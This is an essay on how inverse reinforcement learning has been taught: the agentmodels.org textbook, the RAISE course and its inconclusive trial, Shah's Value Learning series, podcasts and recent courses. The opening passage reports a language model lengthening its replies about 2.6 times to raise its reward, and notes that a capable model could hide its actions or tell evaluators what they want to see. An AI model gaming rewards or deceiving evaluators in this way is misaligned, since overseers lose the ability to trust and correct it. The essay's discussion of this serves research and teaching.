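Some researchers now think learning values from behaviour was the wrong problem to worry about. The leading systems of the 2010s, such as AlphaGo Zero, learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. Language models pick up an understanding of human values during pretraining, by learning to predict enormous amounts of human writing. Transformer reports that Anthropic's guiding principles for its model Claude depend on this understanding, because a model has to understand words like "helpful" and "harmless" before it can follow principles that use them. PARED also depends on it, because a language model supplies its helpfulness scores.

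One reply is that a model can understand values without pursuing them, as with Russell's criminologists. The PARED experiment is a small example. Its language model had learned from human writing, and one of the rewards came from another model's judgement of what was helpful, but the language model still made its replies about 2.6 times as long when that increased its reward.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the stronger claim that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining, not just an understanding of them. Murthy and colleagues' finding that the base model mattered more than the feedback fits this view, though they tested only two base models and one kind of social choice. But human motives include greed and spite as well as kindness, so inheriting a wide range of them would not make a model safe. Amodei puts the chance of things going "really,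 really badly" at 25%. He thinks problems are especially likely when systems become more powerful than people, because they will then have many more ways to act, including hiding what they do.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman. People can read and correct most of what these models produce. A model that understands human values well is easier to teach through those corrections. The same understanding would also help a model with other aims work out which answers its evaluators wanted to see.

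## What does the interactive textbook on modelling agents teach?

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, at agentmodels.org, is a free online introduction to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that assumes only some mathematics and programming. Most other accounts of IRL are research papers for specialists. Owain Evans, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), began writing the textbook in spring 2016. His co-authors were Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. The example of Tom and his two restaurants comes from this textbook.

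The book was part of a larger project on inferring human values. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from powerful technologies, recommended $227,212 for the project. Evans (2020), in *Curriculum Vitae*, dates the grant to 2015–2018 and says he shared it with Stuhlmüller. When the book came out, FHI also credited a grant from Alexander Tamas.

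Kumar gives two reasons for writing the textbook. The authors wanted to reach people who could program but knew little about AI, because they had anecdotal evidence that such material drew people into AI safety. They also wanted to explain their own method to researchers in the field, since their conference papers had been too short to describe the mathematics and software properly.

The book was modelled on *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2016), an earlier online textbook on how people think. That textbook treats learning and reasoning as inference and expresses each theory as a short program. Readers of its first edition could already write and run programs in the browser in a language called Church. The second edition uses WebPPL, as Evans and his co-authors do. The two books often appear together on reading lists, including those of the Center for Brains, Minds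 and Machines at MIT and a course on probabilistic programming at the University of Waterloo.

### Choosing as a kind of inference

WebPPL is a probabilistic programming language, so a program can make random choices and then work out how likely each was, given some result. WebPPL's *Introduction* describes the rest of the language as a restricted form of JavaScript, without loops.

The chapter *Agents as probabilistic programs* opens with Tom, who picks the restaurant he values most. It then uses coins to introduce a second way to choose. A program tosses three coins, discards every outcome that doesn't have exactly two heads, and reports how often the first coin landed heads, which is two times in three.

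The same procedure can make a decision. Suppose Tom wants pizza, which only the Italian restaurant serves. The program picks a restaurant at random, discards the outcomes in which he gets no pizza, and reports which restaurant he went to. Only the Italian one is left, so he should go there. This is called planning as inference, because the program assumes that the goal has been reached and infers which action led to it.

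Discarding outcomes is too crude when a restaurant has good and bad nights. The chapter therefore replaces the strict condition with a command called `factor`, which multiplies the probability of an outcome by the exponential of a chosen number. If that number is the expected value of the meal, the Italian restaurant (3.2) gets a weight of about 25 and the French one (5.3) about 200. Tom then chooses French 89% of the time, which is the softmax rule with β = 1, though the book calls this parameter α.

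The theory of inference does not require rewards to enter as exponentials. In *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) describe an agent's preferences directly as probabilities instead of using rewards. They show that rewards can be derived from these preferences.

One of the textbook's own examples needs no rewards. In the chapter *Multi-agent models*, Alice and Bob have lost their phones and want to end up in the same bar. On their own, each would pick the popular bar 55% of the time. If Alice assumes that Bob will do that, and keeps only the outcomes in which they meet, she picks it 60% of the time. As each reasons about the other in this way to greater depth, the figure rises, reaching 98% at the depth of ten that the chapter uses.

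### Editing the agent

Readers can edit and run the examples on the page. An early one, in *Sequential decision problems: MDPs*, has an agent on a line of whole numbers. It starts at 0, can step left, step right or stay, and gets 1 unit of reward whenever it is at 3. With four actions to take, it walks right and reaches 3 just in time to collect the reward once.

In one exercise, the reader bends the line into a loop, so that a step left from 0 leads to 3. This takes a small change to the function that determines where each move leads. The agent now steps left at once and stays there, collecting 3 units instead of 1. It works out this route from the new layout, without the reader telling it to turn round.

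The agent consists of two functions that call each other. One chooses an action from the expected value of each option. The other calculates those values by simulating the next state and calling the first function to find what the agent would do there. Looking seven steps ahead this way means considering 3⁷, or 2,187, sequences, although the agent could end up in only 15 places. The chapter avoids repeating calculations by storing each result the first time the program computes it.

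Later chapters put the agent in harder environments. In *MDPs and Gridworld in WebPPL*, a hiker called Alice can take a short path above a steep hill or a longer, safer one. On dry ground she takes the short path. If the ground is so wet that she slips sideways on one step in ten, she sets out on the longer one. The chapter contrasts slipping with softmax noise, which adds randomness to her choices rather than to their outcomes. This noise rarely makes her fall, even on the short path.

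The book then covers partial observability, where the agent has to act on its beliefs and may try something, such as an unfamiliar restaurant, just to learn more. Another chapter, *Reinforcement Learning to Learn MDPs*, is about agents that have to discover how their environment works.

### Turning the program round

So far the reader has gone from preferences to behaviour. Going the other way needs very little new code, because in WebPPL one inference can contain another. Here is a complete program for working out Tom's tastes from where he eats:

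```
var worth = function(taste, place) {
  var dish = (place === 'Italian') ? 'pizza' : 'steak';
  return (dish === taste) ? 1 : 0;
};

var tom = function(taste) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var place = uniformDraw(['Italian', 'French']);
    factor(2 * worth(taste, place));
    return place;
  }});
};

Infer({ model() {
  var taste = uniformDraw(['pizza', 'steak']);
  observe(tom(taste), 'Italian');
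  return taste;
}});
```

The function `tom` is the agent, and the last five lines are the query. They pick a possible taste, run `tom` with it, and weight that taste by how likely `tom` was to choose the Italian restaurant. A Tom who likes pizza goes there 88% of the time, so after one Italian dinner the query gives an 88% probability that Tom likes pizza. Repeating the `observe` line for a second dinner raises this to 98%.

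Goodman and Tenenbaum's book teaches the same technique in its chapter *Social cognition*. In one example, Sally presses a button on a vending machine and the reader has to infer which snack she wants. Kjellerstrand's *Sally and the vending machine (3) in Picat* quotes the book's explanation that this outer inference "inverts" the inference Sally makes when choosing a button.

Because the query doesn't depend on how the agent works, a programmer can study a forgetful or impatient Tom by rewriting `tom` and leaving the query almost unchanged. Abbeel and Ng's method, by contrast, is built around an agent whose average behaviour the machine has to match. Evans and colleagues used this flexibility of the query in their work on Alice's doughnuts. The program still needs a lot of computation, because it has to plan afresh for every taste it considers, as the early IRL algorithms did for every reward.

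### Agents who plan badly

After showing how to infer a rational agent's preferences from its behaviour, the book argues that the same method will often give wrong answers about people. *Cognitive biases and bounded rationality* distinguishes two kinds of predictable error. Bounds are limits that any agent with finite memory and time will have, such as forgetting most of the restaurants passed on a walk through a new city. Biases are errors that a simple computer program would easily avoid, such as making a plan and dropping it when temptation comes near. The chapter doesn't treat the distinction as strict, since some biases may be shortcuts for coping with bounds.

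Hyperbolic discounting is the main bias the book covers. *Bounded Agents* adds two kinds of short-sightedness. One agent ignores rewards beyond the next few steps. The other considers all future rewards but assumes that it will soon stop learning. Suppose a restaurant worth 3 is nearby, and two more are further off, one worth 5 and the other 0. The second agent doesn't know which is which, but it could find out by walking up to them and seeing which was full of customers. Because it doesn't expect to learn from what it sees there, it values each at 2.5 and may settle for the 3.

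*Joint inference of biases and preferences I* brings the two halves of the book together. The observer now has to infer everything that defines the agent:

P(agent | actions) ∝ P(agent) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, bᵢ, U, α, k, ν, C).

Here U is what she wants, α is how reliably she chooses, and bᵢ is what she believes at step i. The other three describe her biases: k is how steeply she discounts, ν is whether she foresees her own changes of mind, and C is how far ahead she looks.

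One of its two examples concerns a man who can have chocolate or try a second option. He thinks there is a 30% chance that the second option always gives champagne, which is worth 20 to him, and a 70% chance that it always gives nothing. He picks chocolate. If there are two rounds and he plans perfectly, chocolate must be worth at least 9.2 to him. If there are ten, it must be worth at least 16.2, because trying the second option once could have led to champagne in every remaining round. But a man who looks only one step ahead would pick chocolate if it were worth more than 6, however many rounds were left. An observer who assumes perfect planning may therefore greatly overestimate how much he likes chocolate.

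### The procrastinator

The other example, which Steinhardt and Evans also used, leads to the opposite mistake. A student has ten days to complete a task. Each day she can wait or work, and working lowers her utility by 1. If she works, she gets her reward the next day, less 0.1 for every day she has waited, so the ninth day is the last on which she can work and still be rewarded. She waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

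Two observers watch her. Both know the costs, but not how reliably she chooses or how large the reward is, which could be 0.5 or any of seven values from 2 to 8. The first assumes she doesn't discount the future and makes only random mistakes. The second thinks she may also be a naive hyperbolic discounter, with k equal to 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4.

The first observer sees no reason for the student to wait if she wants the reward. She could still be waiting by accident, but even with α = 1, a student who wanted the reward would wait eight days in a row only about once in 600 times. He therefore becomes almost certain that the reward is worth only 0.5 to her, too little to justify the work. With two days left, he puts the probability that she will do the work at 0.005.

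The second observer has a better explanation. Suppose the reward is 4 and k is 2, so that something one day away counts for a third of its value and something two days away for a fifth. This is how the choice looks to her:

| Day | Working today | Working tomorrow | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 + 4/3 = 0.33 | −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45 | Waits |
| 8 | −1 + 3.3/3 = 0.10 | −1/3 + 3.2/5 = 0.31 | Waits |
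| 9 | −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07 | Too late to earn anything | Works |

Every day until the ninth, she sincerely plans to work tomorrow.

This observer gives a probability of about 0.2 to last-minute work, because many students who wouldn't work even at the end would also have waited. Leaving random mistakes aside, 16 of his 40 combinations of reward and discount rate fit eight days of waiting, and the student works on the ninth day in only four of them. In the other 12, she cares too little about the reward or discounts it too steeply to work even at the last chance. Four in 16 is 25%, and allowing for random mistakes lowers it to about 20%.

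Then she does the work, and both observers have to revise their beliefs. The probabilities in the table come from the chapter, and the average rewards follow from its starting assumptions.

| | Random mistakes only | Discounting allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the reward after eight days | About 0.5 | About 3 |
| Probability that she works on the ninth day | 0.005 | About 0.2 |
| Average estimate of the reward once she has worked | Just under 5 | About 6 |
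| What he concludes about her choices | They are extremely random | They are about as reliable as he thought before |

The observers reach fairly similar estimates of the reward, but they still predict different behaviour from her next time. The first now thinks she chooses almost at random between working and waiting, so he thinks she is slightly more likely than not to do a similar task on the first day. The second expects her to leave it to the last minute again.

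The chapter clearly shows how a wrong model of a person can produce a confident mistake, but the figure of 0.2 depends heavily on the discount rates the authors chose. All four combinations that fit her behaviour have a discount rate k of 2 or 4, and when k is 4, a reward loses 80% of its value if it comes a day late. If the chapter had used only the lower rates, the second observer would have been nearly as surprised as the first.

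As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, the textbook also has to assume that steep discounting is a bias. Caring more about today would explain her behaviour equally well.

### Small worlds and an ageing language

The book's worlds are tiny because its method checks every possibility. The second observer considers 8 rewards, 5 levels of reliability and 5 discount rates, which makes 200 possible students. Ten more unknowns with five values each would multiply that by almost ten million. Several examples carry a warning that they take a while to run, even though the largest maps have only a few dozen squares. The agents and most of their behaviour are invented, so the book explains how such inferences work but doesn't test them on real people.

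The textbook is also incomplete. Kumar wrote in September 2016 that the existing chapters were reasonably polished and that more would follow. The most recent dates on the chapters are from August 2019, and two planned chapters were never written. One of these, *Reinforcement learning techniques*, was to cover linear programming and maximum-margin methods for IRL, but it contains only a note suggesting an appendix on Abbeel and Ng. Readers therefore learn the Bayesian approach to IRL in some depth but little about the algorithms that most later work built on.

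WebPPL has aged too. Kjellerstrand's *My WebPPL page* explains that to run it on his own computer he has to use an old version of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. By June 2026, according to GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org*, nobody was actively maintaining the language. In response, the book's maintainers have kept the site on a 2019 copy of WebPPL and stored copies of all the other software it needs, so changes elsewhere on the web shouldn't break the examples. An automatic check still tests the internal links whenever someone edits the site. A reader in 2026 can therefore still change the student's deadline and rerun the program, but researchers who want to build on the code would probably do better to rewrite it in another language.

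## Which courses and tutorials explained the idea, and did they work?

In March 2019 a small project called RAISE (Road to AI Safety Excellence) began publishing a free online course on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that covered many of the algorithms missing from agentmodels.org. Toon Alfrink had started RAISE as a bachelor's student in the Netherlands. He knew capable people who wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't find a good way to learn it.

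The original plan, still on LessWrong's *Road to AI Safety Excellence*, was for a reader of a popular article about superintelligence to follow a link to lessons on the necessary mathematics, then take the course and earn a certificate. Software would mark the exercises. Some would pose open research problems, and a recruiter would read the answers to find promising people. Volunteers met weekly to turn papers into summaries, lecture scripts and exercises. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, filmed the lectures in pieces of three to six minutes. The organisers thought the work "isn't hard", since one university lecturer can often put a course together in weeks.

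The project took about two years. Alfrink recalls in *RAISE post-mortem* (2019) that more than 80 people signed up to volunteer, but most didn't turn up consistently, so RAISE began to pay people instead. It never had more than two months of funding, and he spent nearly all his time on overhead. Work sped up when the team moved into the EA Hotel, where people on such projects could live for free, and grew to about four full-time staff.

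### Eight lessons

In *RAISE is launching their MVP* (2019), the team promised a lesson every Monday and advised students to set aside a full day a week for it. An MVP, or minimum viable product, is a first version good enough to test on users. RAISE published these lessons:

| Date in 2019 | Subject of the lesson | The idea in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | IRL and the problem of degeneracy | Useless rewards, such as zero everywhere, fit any behaviour |
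| 11 March | Multiple experimentation | Watch the same agent in several environments |
| 18 March | Feature matching | Match the demonstrator's averages without finding her true reward |
| 25 March | Maximum entropy and Bayesian IRL | Allow for mistakes, and keep track of uncertainty |
| 4 April | Maximum causal entropy IRL | Do the same when outcomes are partly luck |
| 8 April | Active reward learning | Let the machine choose what to ask |
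| 15 April | Cooperative IRL | Let the person teach |
| 22 April | Generative adversarial imitation learning | Imitate without recovering a usable reward |

This is a sensible order, because most of the lessons address a difficulty left open by an earlier one. The team also wrote supplementary lessons for students who lacked the background. *IRL 3/8* (RAISE, 2019), for example, supplements the third lesson with one on turning situations into numerical features and another on support vector machines. The second is useful because a support vector machine separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses the same calculation to separate the demonstrator from the policies found so far.

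None of the syllabus's eight lessons is devoted to systematic human error, although Armstrong and Mindermann had published their theorem about it in 2017. A student could finish the course with a good grasp of the algorithms and still not know the main reason to doubt that the algorithms can recover human values.

### A trial without a result

RAISE also tested whether its teaching worked, which few makers of such material do. It ran a randomised controlled trial and held back the fifth lesson for three days to avoid interfering with the trial. The team promised to publish the results within days. In June it reported, in one paragraph without figures, that the result was not positive.

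The team blamed the design of the trial. The trial had few participants, and their scores varied widely, which could have hidden any effect. Nobody had tested them before the lessons, and the team said a one-month deadline from its funder had made such a test nearly impossible.

These are good excuses, as some standard arithmetic shows. Suppose a course raises test scores by d standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% threshold, a trial with two equal groups needs about

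n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each. For a respectable gain of half a standard deviation, that is 63 people per group. If the researchers also give a test beforehand, and its scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the final ones, they can remove about half of the variation and manage with 32. With ten people in each group and no earlier test, they could reliably detect only a gain of about 1.25 standard deviations, which would be remarkable for any course. So a small trial could easily have missed a useful effect, and this one is not evidence that the lessons failed. It isn't evidence that they worked either.

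The team also learned from the exercise that it hardly knew how much people were using the course. Its software couldn't yet show how students moved through the lessons.

### Why RAISE closed

Alfrink attributes the closure to a lack of funding. A major AI safety organisation, which asked him not to name it, stopped its experimental funding, and the Long-Term Future Fund turned down a grant application. When he asked what version of RAISE they would pay for, they answered roughly that they liked the aim but the course wasn't coming together well enough to continue. Another insider told him that the field needed better researchers more than a larger number of them. In June 2019 RAISE announced that it would become a consultancy on AI safety education, but the plan drew heavy criticism, and the project ended soon afterwards.

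Critics later gave two other reasons for doubt. Some thought that a team with no research experience and little background in the subject had taught what was obvious and missed what was useful. Others doubted the course's aim because they expected the most valuable work in AI safety to come from people who ask new questions, a skill that a course can't easily teach. The first criticism seems a fair explanation of why funders lost confidence, though the IRL syllabus was a reasonable choice of topics. The second would apply to almost any introductory course.

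In November 2021 Alfrink added a note comparing RAISE with AGI Safety Fundamentals, a new course from Cambridge that looked likely to succeed. He concluded that the main difference was that the Cambridge organisers assigned existing texts, which made a course "orders of magnitude easier to produce" and let them concentrate on teaching. He thought this mattered more than money or seniority, and was perplexed that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of it.

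He may be a little hard on himself, because RAISE did reuse material in its other main track, which covered iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for building up a capable AI system in stages while keeping it aligned. The team adapted most of that track from Christiano's posts. The Cambridge course also differed in having a known audience, since it grew out of a local reading group whose newcomers kept dropping out because they couldn't follow the papers. When the organisers first opened it to people outside Cambridge, 230 applied. Its students discussed the readings in groups, while RAISE's worked through the lessons alone. Reusing material probably saved a great deal of work, but the discussion groups may have mattered as much to the students.

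### The *Value Learning* sequence

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had already used existing texts to teach IRL to readers interested in AI safety. His *Value Learning*, a series of online posts from late 2018 and early 2019, begins with other people's writing, including Christiano's on the easy goal inference problem and Steinhardt and Evans's on misspecification. Shah arranged these pieces and wrote the argument connecting them. He assumed that readers knew the basics of machine learning and little else.

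The series is almost the reverse of the RAISE course. It explains very well why behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, but it hardly covers algorithms. It also takes up a question that most introductions to IRL skip, which is why anyone would think a machine needs a complete statement of human values. Shah reconstructs the usual argument roughly as follows:

1. People can't exploit an agent much more intelligent than they are.
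2. An agent that nobody can exploit must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.
3. Maximising a slightly wrong utility function can lead to catastrophe.
4. So people must give the machine the right one, or something very close to it.

Shah accepts the second step but thinks it implies nothing about real machines, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, the walker's behaviour maximises her greedy reward, which gives her 1 for whatever she does. A utility function is informative only if it is simple and predicts well, and simple ones often fail outside familiar conditions. If we model a pocket calculator as an agent that wants to give correct answers, we will wrongly predict that it still answers 8 to 5 + 3 after someone hits it with a hammer.

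Shah still thinks people may well build machines that pursue goals, and that these could be dangerous. But if building them is a choice and not a mathematical necessity, people could choose another design, such as a machine that keeps asking for correction or follows social norms. The last part of the series covers these alternatives and narrow value learning. Shah describes his claims as strong and expects many researchers to disagree with them, so a newcomer who reads only this series will see only one side of the dispute. The series has no exercises, but Shah suggested that readers try to disprove each argument and post summaries for others to correct.

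### Podcasts

Shah gave a shorter version in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). He illustrated Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem with a choice between an apple and an orange. If he picks the apple, he may prefer apples, or he may prefer oranges and always choose the opposite of what he wants.

Shah also explains how people can still infer what others want. They assume that others think as they do, without assuming that others want the same things. Shah isn't much of a dancer, but he knows that he does things he enjoys, so when he sees someone dancing hip-hop, he infers that they enjoy it. He adds that this works less well across cultures, and that Americans often struggle to understand how Indians see family expectations.

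Most introductions leave out another of his points, that an observer has to know what else the agent could have done, because the inferred goal depends on the assumed options. Suppose we apply IRL to evolution. If we assume that it could only choose among random mutations, we would probably infer that it maximises reproductive success. But if we assume that it could have created any organism at once, the millions of years it took to produce humans suggest that it wasn't trying to.

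Shah had become less optimistic about IRL by then, partly because an inferred reward might no longer be right after large changes in the world. For instance, if people could copy themselves as software, a rule of one vote per person would let someone win any election by making millions of copies. He recommends using IRL to get decent behaviour in the short term, but advises against optimising an inferred reward far into the future.

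The institute's earlier interview with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Perry also hosted, is better on assistance games. Hadfield-Menell uses two Microsoft products to explain the drawbacks of an obedient machine. Clippy, the animated paperclip in Word, always went away when told to, but it offered help so often that it became a joke. Tay, a chatbot, was so responsive that users of the website 4chan deliberately radicalised it. He also describes a study he did with Smitha Milli, which found that a machine that wrongly assumes people care about only a few things becomes too sure of what they want and disobeys them more often than it should.

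Daniel Filan, a co-author of the interactive textbook, goes into more technical detail on AXRP, his podcast on AI safety research. He interviewed Shah about learning human biases (2020) and Hadfield-Menell about assistance games (2021). The guests in all four interviews explain their own research, so they give good reasons and examples, but the interviews don't teach listeners enough to write an IRL program.

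### Primers and lectures

Gleave and Toyer's primer is for readers comfortable with calculus and probability. They derive maximum causal entropy IRL twice, first by matching features and then by finding the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. The two derivations give the same answer when the reward is a weighted sum of features, but only the second works when the reward is a neural network. The second derivation lets them cover guided cost learning and adversarial IRL in the same notation, so students don't have to reconcile several papers.

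They keep the derivation short by omitting the more general cases in Ziebart's original work. They also give Bayesian IRL only a paragraph and treat human mistakes as random. A safety researcher would therefore also need to read Shah's series, which overlaps very little with them.

University lecturers usually give IRL a single class, and they introduce it in different ways:

- At the University of Utah, Daniel Brown has students guess the reward behind a robot's path before they see a definition, so the class meets the ambiguity before the mathematics.
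- In McGill University's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning. Learning Decisions from Preferences*, IRL is one of four ways to learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The motivating example is the control of a power plant.
- In Berlin, Toussaint starts with value alignment and assistance games, then moves on to IRL and learning from preferences.
- At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Josiah Hanna has students compare IRL with imitation learning, then study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and the fine-tuning of language models.

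The last three lecturers all connect IRL with learning from people's preferences, which is now its best-known relative.

### The 2025 tutorial

Mihaela van der Schaar and Hao Sun, of the University of Cambridge, built a tutorial on that connection and presented it in 2025 at AAAI, a general AI conference, and at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Alignment* (van der Schaar and Sun, 2025) starts with the fundamentals for people new to reinforcement learning, according to its abstract. Their website lists five parts: recent breakthroughs, the inverse problem, learning reward models from data, training language models with those reward models, and lessons from tasks where rewards are rare.

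The tutorial is useful because it gives language-model researchers a clear way to sort methods they may know only by their abbreviations. In their written version, Sun and van der Schaar sort them by whether the learner has a model of the world, a reward, recorded behaviour or people's comparisons. In ordinary reinforcement learning the learner has the first two, but a language model lacks the reward. They also explain what the discount factor means here. If it is 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as one of 300, and if it is lower, the shorter answer is better.

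However, Sun and van der Schaar use "alignment" and "post-training" interchangeably for any training that gives a finished language model particular capabilities, so a model that gets better at mathematics counts as better aligned. Russell meant something different, and a student who learns the word from this tutorial could easily mistake progress on one for progress on the other. None of the tutorial's five parts is devoted to systematic mistakes by the people who supply the data, which is also the main gap in the RAISE syllabus.

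### Accounts for the general public

Russell's *Human Compatible* is the best-known popular case for learning values from behaviour. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is better as a history and follows the researchers, including those at Stanford who had a model helicopter learn stunts from an expert pilot. In a 2017 video for the YouTube channel Computerphile, Robert Miles explained the assistance game as a possible way to keep a robot from resisting its stop button. When RAISE closed, the fund that had turned it down gave Miles a grant to continue his educational work. A nine-minute article in The Gradient goes a little further into the method.

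These accounts explain without equations why anyone would want a machine to infer goals. But the helicopter story makes inferring human values look easier than it is, because the pilot's aim was never in much doubt and he was very good at achieving it.

### Do current courses still teach it?

Machine-learning courses teach inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as the 2025 lectures at McGill and Wisconsin show. Safety courses cover it much less. *Template Session Plans* (2024), from the AI alignment course that grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, includes sessions on human feedback, scalable oversight (supervising systems that are hard for people to check) and interpretability, but none of these is named for IRL. The online safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA lists IRL and cooperative IRL among the ways to do imitation learning.

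Stanford University's graduate course *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) shows how the subject has changed. None of the 18 sessions on its autumn 2026 schedule is named for IRL, but one covers assistance games, another covers bounded rationality, and several cover inferring what people value from what they choose. The guest lecturers include Cassidy Laidlaw, who worked on the Minecraft assistant, and Nivasini Ananthakrishnan, who worked on learning algorithms for assistance games. Students therefore still study most of the problems of IRL, though mainly through choices between options and much less through long sequences of actions.

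The course has its own free online book, Stanford University's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo. It is the closest recent counterpart to agentmodels.org. It has example programs, many in Python, and exercises at three levels of difficulty. Boxes in the text warn readers when a model's assumptions are likely to fail, and Truong, Haupt and Koyejo ask teachers to treat these warnings as seriously as the methods. A central topic of the first chapter is the assumption behind the red-bus, blue-bus problem, that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of the others. Cooperative IRL appears in the fourth chapter, and the last part discusses how to combine people's preferences and whose should count.

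The text is good at showing that methods from different fields are the same. For example, in Elo, the chess rating system, a player's rating rises after a win by a fixed number times (1 − her predicted chance of winning). If that number is 32, a player with a 75% chance gains 8 points for winning, while her opponent would gain 24 for winning. A small step up the gradient of the log-likelihood in the Bradley–Terry model, which is used in RLHF, gives the same update. This gradient is the observed result minus the expected one, as in maximum entropy IRL.

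Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), another online book, covers only RLHF. One chapter, titled *The Nature of Preferences* in Manning's edition, covers the assumptions behind the method and why Lambert thinks it will never be fully solved. Someone who starts with either book will probably learn more about current AI systems than from the RAISE lessons, but less about inferring goals from extended behaviour.

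### What did students learn?

There is very little evidence on whether the courses and tutorials worked. RAISE's trial was inconclusive, and nobody appears to have published a better one for any of the other courses, books or podcasts.

Garriga Alonso set the first part of Shah's series for a reading group at Cambridge (*Ambitious Value Learning*, 2019). Shah answered questions about the series for another group in May 2019, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning Sequence* (2019). Five years later, a curriculum for MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, still linked to the opening post, *What is ambitious value learning?* These examples show that teachers thought the series worth reading, but they don't show how well students understood it.

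Completion rates are slightly more informative. The organisers of the Cambridge course put theirs at 75–80%, compared with about 20% for large open online courses. But they selected applicants and taught them in groups, so the comparison makes the course look better than it should. They also admit that their students were already interested in AI safety, and that nobody can know what those students would have done without the course.

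Other teachers rely on their own impressions. Boaz Barak, who teaches a university course on AI safety, reports in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that his students' small experiments, presented at each lecture, are working well. Stanford collects much more information, through three written quizzes, two oral exams and eight short interviews conducted by an AI system. But without an earlier test or a comparison group, marks can't show how much of what students know by the end of a course they learned from it.

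A better trial would not be very expensive. Researchers could randomly assign about 70 volunteers to Shah's series or to Gleave and Toyer's primer, and test them before and after on cases that neither covers. For example, they could describe a man who pays for a gym membership but never goes, and ask what a machine could conclude about how much he wants to get fit. A volunteer who understands IRL should ask what the machine assumes about how the man plans.
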